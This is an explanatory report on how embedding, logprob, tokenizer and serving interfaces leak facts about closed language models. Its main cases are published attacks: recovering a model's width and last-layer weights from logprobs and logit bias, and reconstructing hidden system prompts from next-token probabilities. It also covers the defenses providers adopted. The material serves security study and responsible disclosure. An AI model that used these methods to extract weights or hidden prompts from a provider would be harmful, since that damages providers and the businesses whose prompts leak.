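# What Embedding, Logprob, Tokenizer and Serving Interfaces Reveal About Closed AI Models

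## What a closed model's public interfaces return

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training to improve its predictions. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and examine its internals. Most of the companies with the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights of their leading models on their own machines. They sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive replies. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only in this way.

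Customers pay mainly for a model's text replies, which come with other data such as the number of tokens (units of text) billed. Providers also offer separate tools that turn a text into a list of numbers or measure its length. An auxiliary endpoint is any public interface or tool around a model that returns something other than its ordinary text reply. Providers built these endpoints for commercial purposes such as billing and search, but some also reveal facts that the providers refuse to publish.

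### What the companies keep secret

OpenAI became more secretive about its models in stages. It described GPT-3 in a long research paper. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) recounts how, for later models, the company moved to a technical report that left out the architecture, and then to separate launch posts, model pages and system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release).

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) broke with earlier practice by reporting the model's exam results but not its architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models". Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2 the same year. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes both companies and explains that they withhold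 these details because the models are expensive to train and knowing more about a model makes it easier to attack.

By 2026 even the explanation was shorter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests in great detail, but its section on data and training is a few general sentences about diverse datasets, the filtering of personal information and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers. The section doesn't give the model's size or explain how OpenAI built it. Anthropic is no more forthcoming. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Claude Opus 5 as undisclosed.

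### One request, step by step

When a customer sends a question to a chat model, a small separate program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which becomes six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of about 100,000 entries for GPT-4, and the model works only with those numbers.

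Because providers charge by the token, they have to let customers count the tokens in a text. OpenAI releases its tokenizer as open-source software. Anthropic's *Count tokens in a Message* documents an endpoint that returns only the count. Both reveal information about how text is tokenized before the model runs.

The model then represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's hidden dimension, or width. A stack of layers updates these lists in sequence, mixing in information from the rest of the text, and the number of layers is the model's depth. No public interface returns these intermediate lists, but users can measure the delay before the first token of the reply. This delay partly reflects the model's size, since a wide, deep model needs more arithmetic than a small one. Security researchers call a by-product such as this delay a side channel. The delay also depends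 on the speed of the hardware and the number of other customers in the queue. Prompt caching makes the timing even harder to interpret, because the provider stores the computation on the start of a prompt and later requests with the same start run faster.

After the last layer the model holds one list of numbers, h, from which it has to predict the next token. The output matrix, W, turns this list into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

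z = W · h

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in h, and it has far more rows than columns. Carlini and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta with widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. A model of width 4,096 computes 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers, so it cannot produce most combinations of scores. This limit, called the softmax bottleneck, is why lists of scores can reveal a model's width, as researchers showed on OpenAI's production models in 2024.

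The softmax function, which gives the bottleneck its name, converts the logits into probabilities. For token i,

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(V))]

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities come to about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. Their natural logarithms, the logprobs, are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between the logprobs are the same as the gaps between the logits, exactly 1 each time. If every logit rose by 5, the probabilities would not move. Someone who sees the logprobs therefore knows the logits too, except for one constant that all of them share. The softmax hides very little.

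The model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's interfaces, documents two options that apply at this step. One returns the logprob of each token in the reply, along with those of up to 20 of the most likely candidates at each position. The other, logit bias, lets the customer raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The interface applies the bias before the softmax and returns logprobs computed after it, so a customer with both options can change the scores and see how the logprobs respond. OpenAI warns that support for its options differs from model to model, particularly among the newer models that reason before answering, and providers have cut back on these two since 2024.

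The finished reply comes with metadata that includes the number of tokens in the prompt and in the reply, the number of prompt tokens read from the cache, and the number of tokens the model used for reasoning. The metadata also includes a "system fingerprint", now deprecated, which represents the configuration of the backend that runs the model. OpenAI intended it to help customers who wanted repeatable results notice when the backend had changed.

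OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* describes an endpoint that takes a text and returns a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Customers use it for search and for sorting documents. The lists come from dedicated embedding models, not from the chat models, so anything an embedding reveals is about the embedding model or the input text and not directly about GPT-6 Astra.

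### The model, the service and the other customers

The outputs along this path carry information about different things, and a single output can carry several at once.

| Output | Where it arises | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts | Tokenizer | How the tokenizer cuts text, and through that something about the text its makers built it from |
| Logprobs, with or without logit bias | After the output matrix | The model's width and properties of its last layer |
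| Text embeddings | A separate embedding model | Properties of that embedding model and of the embedded text |
| Response time | Every step | Model size, hardware and load; with a shared cache, other customers' prompts |
| Cached-token count | Prompt cache | How the provider stores and reuses work |
| System fingerprint | Server configuration | Changes in the machinery behind the model |

A model's width is a property of the model and stays the same for as long as the provider serves those weights. Properties of the serving system, such as the hardware or the number format in which the provider runs the weights, can change at any time without notice. Confusing the two leads to errors. If the same question gets a different answer the next day, the provider may have replaced the model, or it may only have moved the model to different chips.

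Revealing facts about other users is a separate matter because the harm falls on those users, who have no part in the debate over whether AI companies should be more open. If a provider let customers share one prompt cache, an unusually fast response would show that another customer had recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

### What counts as a leak

A leak is a fact about a closed model, or the service around it, that the provider did not choose to publish but an outsider infers from what a public interface returns. The outsider is a paying customer who, without breaking in, uses the service more or less as designed and draws a conclusion the provider did not expect.

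This section leaves out whatever a company publishes on purpose, even reluctantly. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document under the European Union's AI Act, is the best recent example. It names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as one source of text, dates the newest data to no later than 6 August 2026, and lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic training data. It gives more detail about training data than the system card does, but it is still coarse. For the amount of text, OpenAI ticked the top box on the form, more than 10 trillion tokens, which would cover 11 trillion as well as 100 trillion. OpenAI's documentation also discloses the default length of its embeddings, which is 1,536 numbers for the smaller current model and 3,072 for the larger.

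*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated GPT-4's parameter count (its number of individual weights) without using anything the model returned, so its figure is an educated guess and not a leak. It started from a graph in OpenAI's own report and from scaling laws, the published rules of thumb that relate a model's size, data and computing power to its performance. The first calculation implied about 28 trillion tokens of training text, some 60 times what was available when OpenAI trained GPT-3. Because that looked implausible, the paper switched to calculations for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and arrived at 2 trillion tokens and around 1.1 trillion parameters. The reasoning is sensible enough, but a different assumption about the architecture would have produced a different number.

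Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a 2026 method, estimates a model's size from how many obscure factual questions it answers correctly, on the theory that storing more facts takes more weights. It belongs with the educated guesses even though it queries the closed model, because it receives only ordinary text and relies on a correlation among open models to convert the score into a parameter count.

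The last related threat is file theft, in which someone copies the weights from a provider's servers and gets the entire model at once. Providers guard against this with ordinary computer security. OpenAI, for example, reports encryption and stricter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights. These measures don't prevent leaks through an API, because the API has to use the real weights to answer any query.

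### Copying a model by asking it questions

Concern about such leaks predates chatbots and began with model stealing, the recovery of a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied the prediction services that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML sold at the time. Customers could upload data, have the service train a simple model, and query that model for predictions. Google and BigML also let customers charge others for using their models. Most of these services returned a confidence value with each answer, which made the models easier to steal.

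Logistic regression shows why. This simple model takes an input x of d numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant β and squeezes the total into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + β)))

Anyone can undo the function that squeezes the weighted sum into a probability. Each query then gives a linear equation with d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are generally enough to solve for the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues trained four target models in their own accounts and copied them. Copying a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The hardest of the four, a decision tree on BigML, took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. All four copies agreed with the originals on every test input.

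The obvious remedy, returning the answer without the confidence, made copying harder but did not prevent it. The researchers still built copies that matched the original on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Providers of language models now face a similar choice about whether to return logprobs.

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two motives for copying a model. Thieves want a good model without paying to develop one, so they care about accuracy, which is how often the copy gives the right answer. Attackers on reconnaissance want a replica on which to rehearse an attack against the original, so they care about fidelity, which is how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. If the original misreads a handwritten 7 as a 1, an accurate copy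 should read it as 7 and a faithful one as 1. The strictest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the copy and the original agree on every possible input.

The usual way to achieve accuracy is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Distillation is not illicit in itself, and OpenAI's API has an option to store replies for use in the company's distillation product. It becomes model stealing when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it, and providers are now quite worried about large campaigns of this kind.

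Distillation rarely recovers a model's exact function. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the best replica agreed with its target only 93.4% of the time, even though the attacker had all of the target's training data and settings. Exact methods instead treat the network as a set of equations and solve for the weights, as can be done with logistic regression.

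Even a perfect solution can only narrow a network down to a family of networks that behave identically, so queries can never identify the provider's exact weights. In a simple network, for example, doubling all the weights going into one unit and halving the weights coming out of it leaves the network's behavior unchanged, as does reordering the units. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some networks are impractical to copy from inputs and outputs alone. They constructed networks that return zero almost everywhere, so that anyone copying them has to find a tiny region by chance. With inputs that take 256 possible values, copying such a network only 30 units wide would take on the order of 10²⁴ queries. These are contrived worst cases, and the same researchers recovered the weights of ordinary two-layer networks from queries alone. Others later extended this work to deeper networks.

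The exact methods had not been extended to large language models, and Carlini and colleagues list the obstacles. These methods change an input by a minute amount and measure how the output shifts, but a language model takes only whole tokens. They also rely on units of one simple type, ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases, and an attacker can work out the weights from the creases. Language models use smoother units, and the methods have no equations for components such as attention, which relates tokens to one another. Language models are also orders of magnitude larger than the earlier targets, and their APIs round off the numbers, while Jagielski's group had worked with high-precision outputs.

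In 2024, Carlini and colleagues avoided these obstacles by recovering only the model's last layer. They started at the output, where the computation is a single matrix multiplication, whereas earlier attacks started at the input and tried to work through the whole network. They saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer.

### How far to trust a finding

Claims about the inside of a closed model are hard to check because usually only its developer knows the answer and keeps it secret. Three grades of evidence help track how well each claim has held up.

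- **Confirmed by the provider.** The company has told the researchers, or the public, that the finding is correct. OpenAI did this for the widths that Carlini and colleagues recovered from five of its models.
- **Validated only on open models.** The researchers tried the method on models with published weights, where they could look up the right answer, and have no check on a closed one.
- **Inferred without confirmation.** Somebody has applied a method or an argument to a closed model and obtained a number, and nobody who knows the truth has commented. The 1.1 trillion parameters for GPT-4 are of this grade.

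NightVision is a good example of the middle grade. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 32 open models. NightVision's width estimates were off by 23% on average, but they were exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. Because the true widths of open models are known, the researchers can measure and publish their errors. It is less clear how well those error rates apply to a commercial service, especially for methods that rely on timing, because an outsider doesn't know what hardware the provider uses or how many other requests it is handling.

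The grade applies to one claim about one model. A method confirmed on one model still gives an unconfirmed number when applied to another. Confirmation is also scarce where people most want it. Carlini and colleagues could publish the widths of three of their five models because OpenAI had already retired them. For the other two, both versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, OpenAI confirmed the figures but asked the researchers not to publish them.

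## How logprobs revealed the width of production models

In March 2024, two research groups independently published nearly the same method for measuring a closed model's width from its logprobs. OpenAI gave Carlini's group permission and confirmed its results. The other group, at the University of Southern California, had only an unconfirmed estimate.

Both groups relied on the softmax bottleneck. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues and notes that researchers have mostly treated it as a limit on what a model can express. The same limit leaves a pattern in the outputs that depends on the model's width.

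### A model with one number inside

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of one, so its hidden state h is a single number, and suppose its output matrix W is the column (1, 2, −1). The logits are W times h, so a hidden state of 2 gives (2, 4, −2) and a hidden state of 3 gives (3, 6, −3). Both of these points, and every other list of logits the model can produce, lie on one straight line through the origin in three-dimensional space.

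No prompt can make this model output (2, 4, 0). The first token can also never get the highest score, because the second token scores highest when h is positive and the third scores highest when h is negative. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) point out in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that real models may also have tokens that can never get the highest score, whatever text comes before them.

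The logits of a model of width two would lie on a plane instead of a line. In general, the logits are a weighted sum of the columns of W, so the number of independent directions they vary in can't exceed the model's width.

An outsider who doesn't know the width can therefore find it by counting the directions. In the toy model, the second output is 1.5 times the first, so it adds no new direction and the count stays at one. In a model of width 2,048, each new output generally adds a direction until the count reaches 2,048, and every later output is a combination of earlier ones.

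The count also works on logprobs, which are what APIs return. The logprobs of the two toy outputs are about (−2.13, −0.13, −6.13) and (−3.05, −0.05, −9.05), which are no longer multiples of each other. Subtracting each list's average removes the constant that the softmax added and leaves (0.67, 2.67, −3.33) and (1, 4, −5), where the second is again 1.5 times the first.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes a vocabulary much larger than the width as the common case, so the bottleneck is not limited to models from 2024.

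### Counting directions when the numbers are noisy

Real outputs never line up perfectly, because computers round numbers and production models often use low-precision formats. Suppose rounding turns the toy outputs into (2, 4.1, −2) and (3, 5.9, −3). These now point in different directions, so a count that ignores rounding would give a width of two.

Singular values solve this problem. They measure how strongly a collection of lists extends in each of a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the strongest. For the two noisy lists, they are about 8.8 and 0.08. The second value is more than a hundred times smaller than the first, so it makes sense to treat the lists as one real direction plus some noise. With a real model, researchers sort thousands of singular values from largest to smallest and look for the point where they suddenly drop.

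Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, used a small artificial model of width 64 to test how much noise this drop can survive. Without added noise, the singular values fell by fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th. With noise on the same scale as the logits, the 64th value was still about 2.6 times the 65th, and the estimated width was still 64. Estimates of the output matrix were more sensitive, with error growing in proportion to the noise. This is a toy result, but it suggests that a provider would have to add a lot of noise to its logprobs to hide the model's width.

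### Six open models and five closed ones

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six models with published weights. It gave the correct width for Pythia-6.9B (4,096), LLaMA 7B (4,096) and LLaMA 65B (8,192). It gave 1,599 instead of 1,600 for GPT-2 XL, and 2,047 instead of 2,048 for Pythia-1.4B. They attributed the missing dimension in Pythia-1.4B to the way the model rescales its hidden state just before the output matrix.

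The sixth model, GPT-2 Small, has a nominal width of 768, but the method returned 757. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues examined the model's hidden states across 10,000 queries. At the model's normal numerical precision, those states spanned only 757 dimensions. At a much higher precision they spanned all 768, but the last dozen or so contributed extremely little. The method had correctly measured the number of dimensions the model actually uses, which can be smaller than its nominal width.

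Commercial APIs are harder to study because they don't return a score for every token. At the time, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, but it also offered logit bias. The researchers combined the two to recover the complete outputs, then counted directions as before.

The researchers applied the method to five OpenAI models available on 1 January 2024, the only production models for which they had permission in advance. The interfaces to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 were also vulnerable to it, but the researchers published no width for either model.

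| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths, including the two withheld ones, which is a good reason to take the method seriously on models whose owners don't disclose the width.

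The researchers recovered the output matrix only for ada and babbage, two members of the GPT-3 family. For the other three models, they calculated the cost but did not recover the matrix, to keep the weights secure. The typical error was 0.0005 in one recovered matrix and 0.0007 in the other, compared with about 0.02 for randomly initialized weights in the tests on open models.

The outputs of ada and babbage also indicated that both models use LayerNorm. Most language models rescale the hidden state before the last layer, commonly with LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the numbers in the hidden state, which removes one dimension, and RMSNorm skips that subtraction. An added constant usually hides the missing dimension, but after the researchers corrected for it, both models' outputs had one dimension fewer than the hidden state, as expected with LayerNorm. This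 fits the public history of GPT-3, which took almost all of its architecture from GPT-2.

To check for false positives, the researchers ran the same test on Gopher-7B, a model with a published design but private weights. It uses RMSNorm, and they found no missing dimension. They did not run the test on the GPT-3.5 models because they had already deleted that data.

### From discovery to publication

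Carlini and colleagues thought of the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it. They did not realize until October 2023 that it would work on the APIs of production models such as ChatGPT. They built a proof of concept in November, and in December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also notified several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack worked there. Anthropic was not vulnerable to this version because it had not offered logit bias.

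The researchers then waited the 90 days customary in computer security before publishing. Google changed its API at the end of that period, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper appeared later that month. After checking their results with OpenAI, they destroyed all the data from the attack.

They defended publication by arguing that the weakness existed whether or not anyone wrote about it, and that others were likely to find it. The second point was hard to dispute because Finlayson's group had just found the same weakness.

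### The estimate of 4,600

Finlayson and colleagues tested their version on open Pythia models with widths between 512 and 1,024, and the singular values dropped exactly at each model's known width. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, and the drop came between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values.

The researchers didn't believe that the true width was 4,600, because designers traditionally choose a power of two. They guessed 4,096, the nearest one below. Errors in the data could explain the difference, since a corrupted output usually points in a new direction and so adds one to the measured width. About 504 corrupted outputs would make a model of width 4,096 seem to have a width of 4,600. The API was also returning slightly different outputs for identical requests, which the researchers had to correct for and which was an obvious possible source of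 errors.

The argument about errors is sound, but it shows only that the true width could be lower than 4,600. The choice of 4,096 depends on developers' habit of using powers of two, which they break too often to support that choice. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and Meta used widths of 5,120 and 6,656 in LLaMA. A width of 4,608, which is 9 times 512, is also convenient for hardware and lies inside the measured range, so it would not require any outputs to have been corrupted.

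OpenAI's confirmation of Carlini's figures covered two other versions of GPT-3.5, so it doesn't settle the width of 0125, the version Finlayson's group studied. The group measured that the model's outputs spanned about 4,600 directions, but the width of 4,096 is a guess.

### Why width does not give size

People mostly want to know a model's width because they hope to learn its size, meaning its total number of parameters. In an ordinary "dense" model, which uses all its weights for every token, each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention normally uses four square matrices with width × width entries each. The feed-forward part expands the hidden state to about four times its width and shrinks it again, which takes another eight times width × width entries. Adding these up gives a rule of thumb:

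parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

At a width of 4,096, one layer has about 201 million parameters, so a model with 32 layers has about 6.4 billion and one with 64 layers has about 12.9 billion. The outputs reveal the width but not the number of layers, so they are consistent with either size.

Different developers tend to choose similar widths for models of similar size, which narrows the range of likely parameter counts somewhat. Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA 7B, for example, are almost the same size and both have a width of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues argue that gpt-3.5-turbo probably also used about 7 billion parameters per token, because models that are unusually wide or narrow for their size often perform worse. This is reasonable, but the estimate depends on the width, which is uncertain. The formula squares the width, so using 4,608 instead of 4,096 raises the estimate by 27%.

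The link between width and total size is much weaker still in mixture-of-experts models, because each layer holds several alternative feed-forward parts. Suppose each of 32 layers has eight alternatives and uses two for each token. At a width of 4,096, the model would use about 10.7 billion parameters per token but contain about 36.5 billion. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, gpt-3.5-turbo may have far more than 7 billion parameters in total. Many later large models use this design, so width is now a poorer guide to total size than it was for GPT-3.

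### What stayed hidden

Even with perfect data, nobody can work out the exact output matrix from a model's outputs. In the toy model, an output matrix of (1, 2, −1) with hidden states 2 and 3 gives the same logits as an output matrix of (2, 4, −2) with hidden states 1 and 1.5, so nobody can tell from the logits alone which matrix the model uses.

In a model of realistic width, the single factor of two becomes a whole matrix of unknown numbers, G, with as many rows and columns as the model is wide:

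z = W · h = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · h)

Here G⁻¹ is the inverse of G, so the two always cancel. For babbage, G has about 4.2 million entries. Carlini and colleagues recovered W · G for some G they couldn't determine. They measured the error after aligning the recovered matrix with the real one, which an outsider without the real weights could not do.

Geometry can remove part of the ambiguity. Khilar explains that the rescaling before the last layer gives every hidden state the same length, so the hidden states lie on a sphere. The output matrix stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, whose exact shape shows how the matrix stretches space and leaves only a rotation unknown. Carlini's group proved that finding this shape was possible but had no efficient way to do it. Khilar did it on the toy model of width 64.

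Someone who has only logits can't recover the rotation, because rotating all the hidden states and rotating the output matrix to compensate would leave every output unchanged. Carlini and colleagues proved that all commonly used designs allow this. They mention one theoretical exception. Providers often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, and just one of the infinitely many candidate matrices would fit that precision exactly. Searching for that matrix is computationally intractable in general, although particular cases might be easier.

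The method also recovers only the last layer, because nonlinear steps in the earlier layers destroy the simple pattern it relies on. In LLaMA 7B, the output matrix has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the extracted layer. They cared more about having shown that an outsider could extract any exact parameters at all from a production model.

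It is not known whether a better attack could recover deeper layers. Khilar argues that a better method may not be enough, because very different lower layers can produce identical outputs. In one toy example, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in a matrix one layer down could change without affecting any output. Khilar also built two versions of that layer, with internal widths of 32 and 34, that no one could tell apart from the model's outputs. The example exaggerates the problem because its inputs varied in only 8 directions, which left most of the matrix unused. A real model reads far more varied text and probably uses many more of its weights. Khilar does not prove that recovering deeper layers is impossible for realistic models.

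### Learning a model's behavior from its logits

Someone who cannot recover a model's weights might still copy its behavior. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to think that this is much easier with logits than with text.

Golowich and colleagues imagine a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation. Each cell holds, roughly, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that continuation after that beginning. The softmax bottleneck restricts this table only for continuations of a single token. They examined samples of the full table for several open models, including versions of OLMo, Llama and Gemma, and found a similar restriction for longer continuations. Every row could be closely approximated by combining rows from the same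 limited set. The number of rows needed is the table's rank, so they say these models have "low logit rank".

This longer pattern seems to come from what models learn about language and not simply from the shape of their last layer. A freshly initialized OLMo model already has a softmax bottleneck but doesn't show the pattern, which emerges early in training.

The main theorem on learning covers models of rank exactly r and assumes that the learner can choose any text and see all the logits for the next token. Under those conditions, an algorithm can produce an imitation of the model with an error as small as the learner likes. The work grows only polynomially with r, the vocabulary size, the text length and the precision required, so doubling any one of these multiplies the work by at most a roughly fixed factor. The imitation is a simpler kind of network that assigns nearly the same probabilities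 to texts, so it reveals nothing definite about the original's layers or weights.

Ordinary text is not enough for such a guarantee. Golowich and colleagues prove this with a puzzle called noisy parity, in which a secret selection of bits determines each answer and some answers are wrong. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can find the secret selection. A model of low logit rank can have this puzzle built into it, and someone can then solve it efficiently with access to the model's logits but not from its text alone. This is a worst case, since companies don't train chatbots on noisy parity, and distillation from plain text often works well in practice.

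Real models have only approximately low rank, so the first theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), by the same researchers, proves a version for approximately low-rank models, provided the approximation improves quickly as the rank increases. In OLMo2-1B, the open model they measured, the error fell only as about the −0.1 power of the rank, so halving it would take a rank about a thousand times as large. The researchers acknowledge that their theorem needs a much faster decline.

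They did get a simplified version of their algorithm to imitate TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The copy wrote mostly readable sentences, though one described a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

Limited access is another obstacle. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* that results like these assume complete lists of probabilities, while most commercial APIs return only the top few. For now, the theorems are best read as a warning about what full logits would allow, not as evidence that anyone can cheaply copy a leading commercial model.

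### Recovering a hidden prompt

Logprobs also carry information about the text the model has just read. This matters because many businesses build products on someone else's model and put hidden instructions before each customer's message. If those instructions leak, the leak harms the business that wrote them or a person whose details they contain.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment to show that next-token probabilities contain information about earlier text. They took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token probabilities for the two versions at later points in the passage. The probabilities of the likely tokens became almost identical further from the changed word. Small differences remained among the unlikely tokens, but these differences would not be visible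 in the model's text.

They then trained a second model to guess a prompt from the next-token probabilities that followed it. It recovered 27% of test prompts word for word from Llama 2 7B and 23% from the chat version. The researchers also tried 20 requests that asked the model to repeat its instructions. None of them recovered a prompt exactly from the chat version. On the base version, the best request recovered 37%, more than the second model did, but the researchers could identify it only after seeing the results. The advantage of using probabilities was therefore clearest on models trained to behave as assistants, which are also the ones businesses mostly use.

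Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, roughly doubled the success rate with a method called PILS. The softmax bottleneck let them compress a list of tens of thousands of logprobs to about as many numbers as the model is wide, without losing information. This compression let them use the logprobs from many tokens of the reply instead of only the first, which helps because parts of a prompt may not clearly affect the logprobs until the reply gets to them. In one example the prompt asked about a time "when you felt afraid", and the words "felt" and "afraid" became recoverable only after several tokens of the reply.

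The results depended heavily on the kind of prompt and on the model:

| Target model | Prompts like those in training | Requests for code | General conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, best earlier method | 23% | 17% | 7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, PILS | 51% | 60% | 13% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, PILS | 33% | 22% | 5% |

These rates count only exact recoveries, and many of the failures were close to the original. Even for general conversation on Llama 2 Chat, the recovered text shared most of its words with the original. The best earlier method differs by column, and the 17% for code came from a technique that used only the model's text.

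These tests all used open models, where researchers can read every logprob for free, so the percentages don't apply to a commercial service that shows only a few. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 was harder because Meta had trained it more thoroughly to follow instructions and behave safely. Their results for it are preliminary, and researchers have continued to work on the problem with newer methods such as *PTP* (2026).

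## What restricted logprob interfaces still reveal

The 2024 width measurements relied on combining logprobs with logit bias. By early March 2024, Google and OpenAI had both limited customers' use of the two options in one request, which Carlini and colleagues call the simplest defense.

OpenAI kept both options in its API, but developers found that the logprobs no longer included the effect of any bias the customer set. Customers could still use a bias to make the model more or less likely to choose a word.

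The change made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. A large enough bias still makes an unlikely token win, and the size of the bias needed shows how far behind the token was. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison, the best method with logprobs needed one query for every four logits, while the best method without them needed 3.7 queries per logit. They estimated that working without logprobs cost about ten times as much overall. Their most expensive width measurement had cost $800, and a competitor could easily afford ten times that.

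The change also disrupted legitimate research. One researcher was testing how much OpenAI's chat models could infer about people from their essays, including their gender and sexual orientation. The experiment compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, and could use logit bias to bring a missing answer into the returned list. In March 2024 the code stopped working. OpenAI had emailed some customers about the change but had not announced it publicly. The study could continue because the few logprobs still available nearly always included the answers it needed. The researcher complained that the change had mainly made some research much harder, and had heard of no attempt to steal weights that it would have stopped. The researcher later moved somewhat towards the view that Carlini's group had been right to report the weakness.

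### Other defenses and what they cost

A provider could remove logit bias altogether, but developers would lose a way to force replies into a fixed format and to imitate fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task). Carlini and colleagues suggest a block-list as a compromise, which would let customers ban tokens but not adjust their scores by chosen amounts. This would preserve only the simplest uses of logit bias.

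Adding random noise to the logits would also work, but it makes them less useful to everyone, including customers who use them to judge a model's confidence. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits specifically to hide the width, which an attacker needs before recovering the output matrix. Khilar's tests with added noise suggest that a small alteration may not be enough.

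A provider could limit the number of biased requests for any one prompt, because the attack needs at least as many logits per prompt as the model's width. But the limit could not be based on the model's real width without revealing it. The provider would also have to record every customer's requests and, since one attacker can open many accounts, pool those records across customers, which creates a privacy risk. It could instead use software to detect suspicious patterns of requests, but researchers have often evaded such detectors.

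The remaining options change the model itself. A provider could remove the softmax bottleneck by replacing the output matrix with two layers that have a nonlinearity between them and a hidden dimension larger than the vocabulary. But for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second layer alone would need more than 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million for an ordinary output matrix of width 4,096.

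Disguising the width is much cheaper. After training, the provider adds columns to the output matrix and feeds them random noise, which is too weak to affect the replies noticeably but strong enough to make the columns look real. Carlini's group used this trick to make GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. Outside researchers would no longer be able to tell a wide model from a padded one.

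### Which models still return logprobs

Papers from 2026 differ on how many logprobs customers can still get. In April, *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) listed some services that returned 20 logprobs per position and others that returned none. In May, Nie and colleagues described lists of 5 or 20 as typical. In July, Ellis and colleagues wrote that most providers had cut back to a single logprob, for the token the model chose.

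Much of the disagreement arises because OpenAI restricts logprobs when a model reasons before answering. A contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, notes that the company's reasoning models have lacked logprobs since the first one, o1-preview. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, an undated guide, tells developers to remove the logprob options from any request unless they have switched reasoning off. Developers can switch it off in the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna and the older GPT-6 Sol, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore return no logprobs. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

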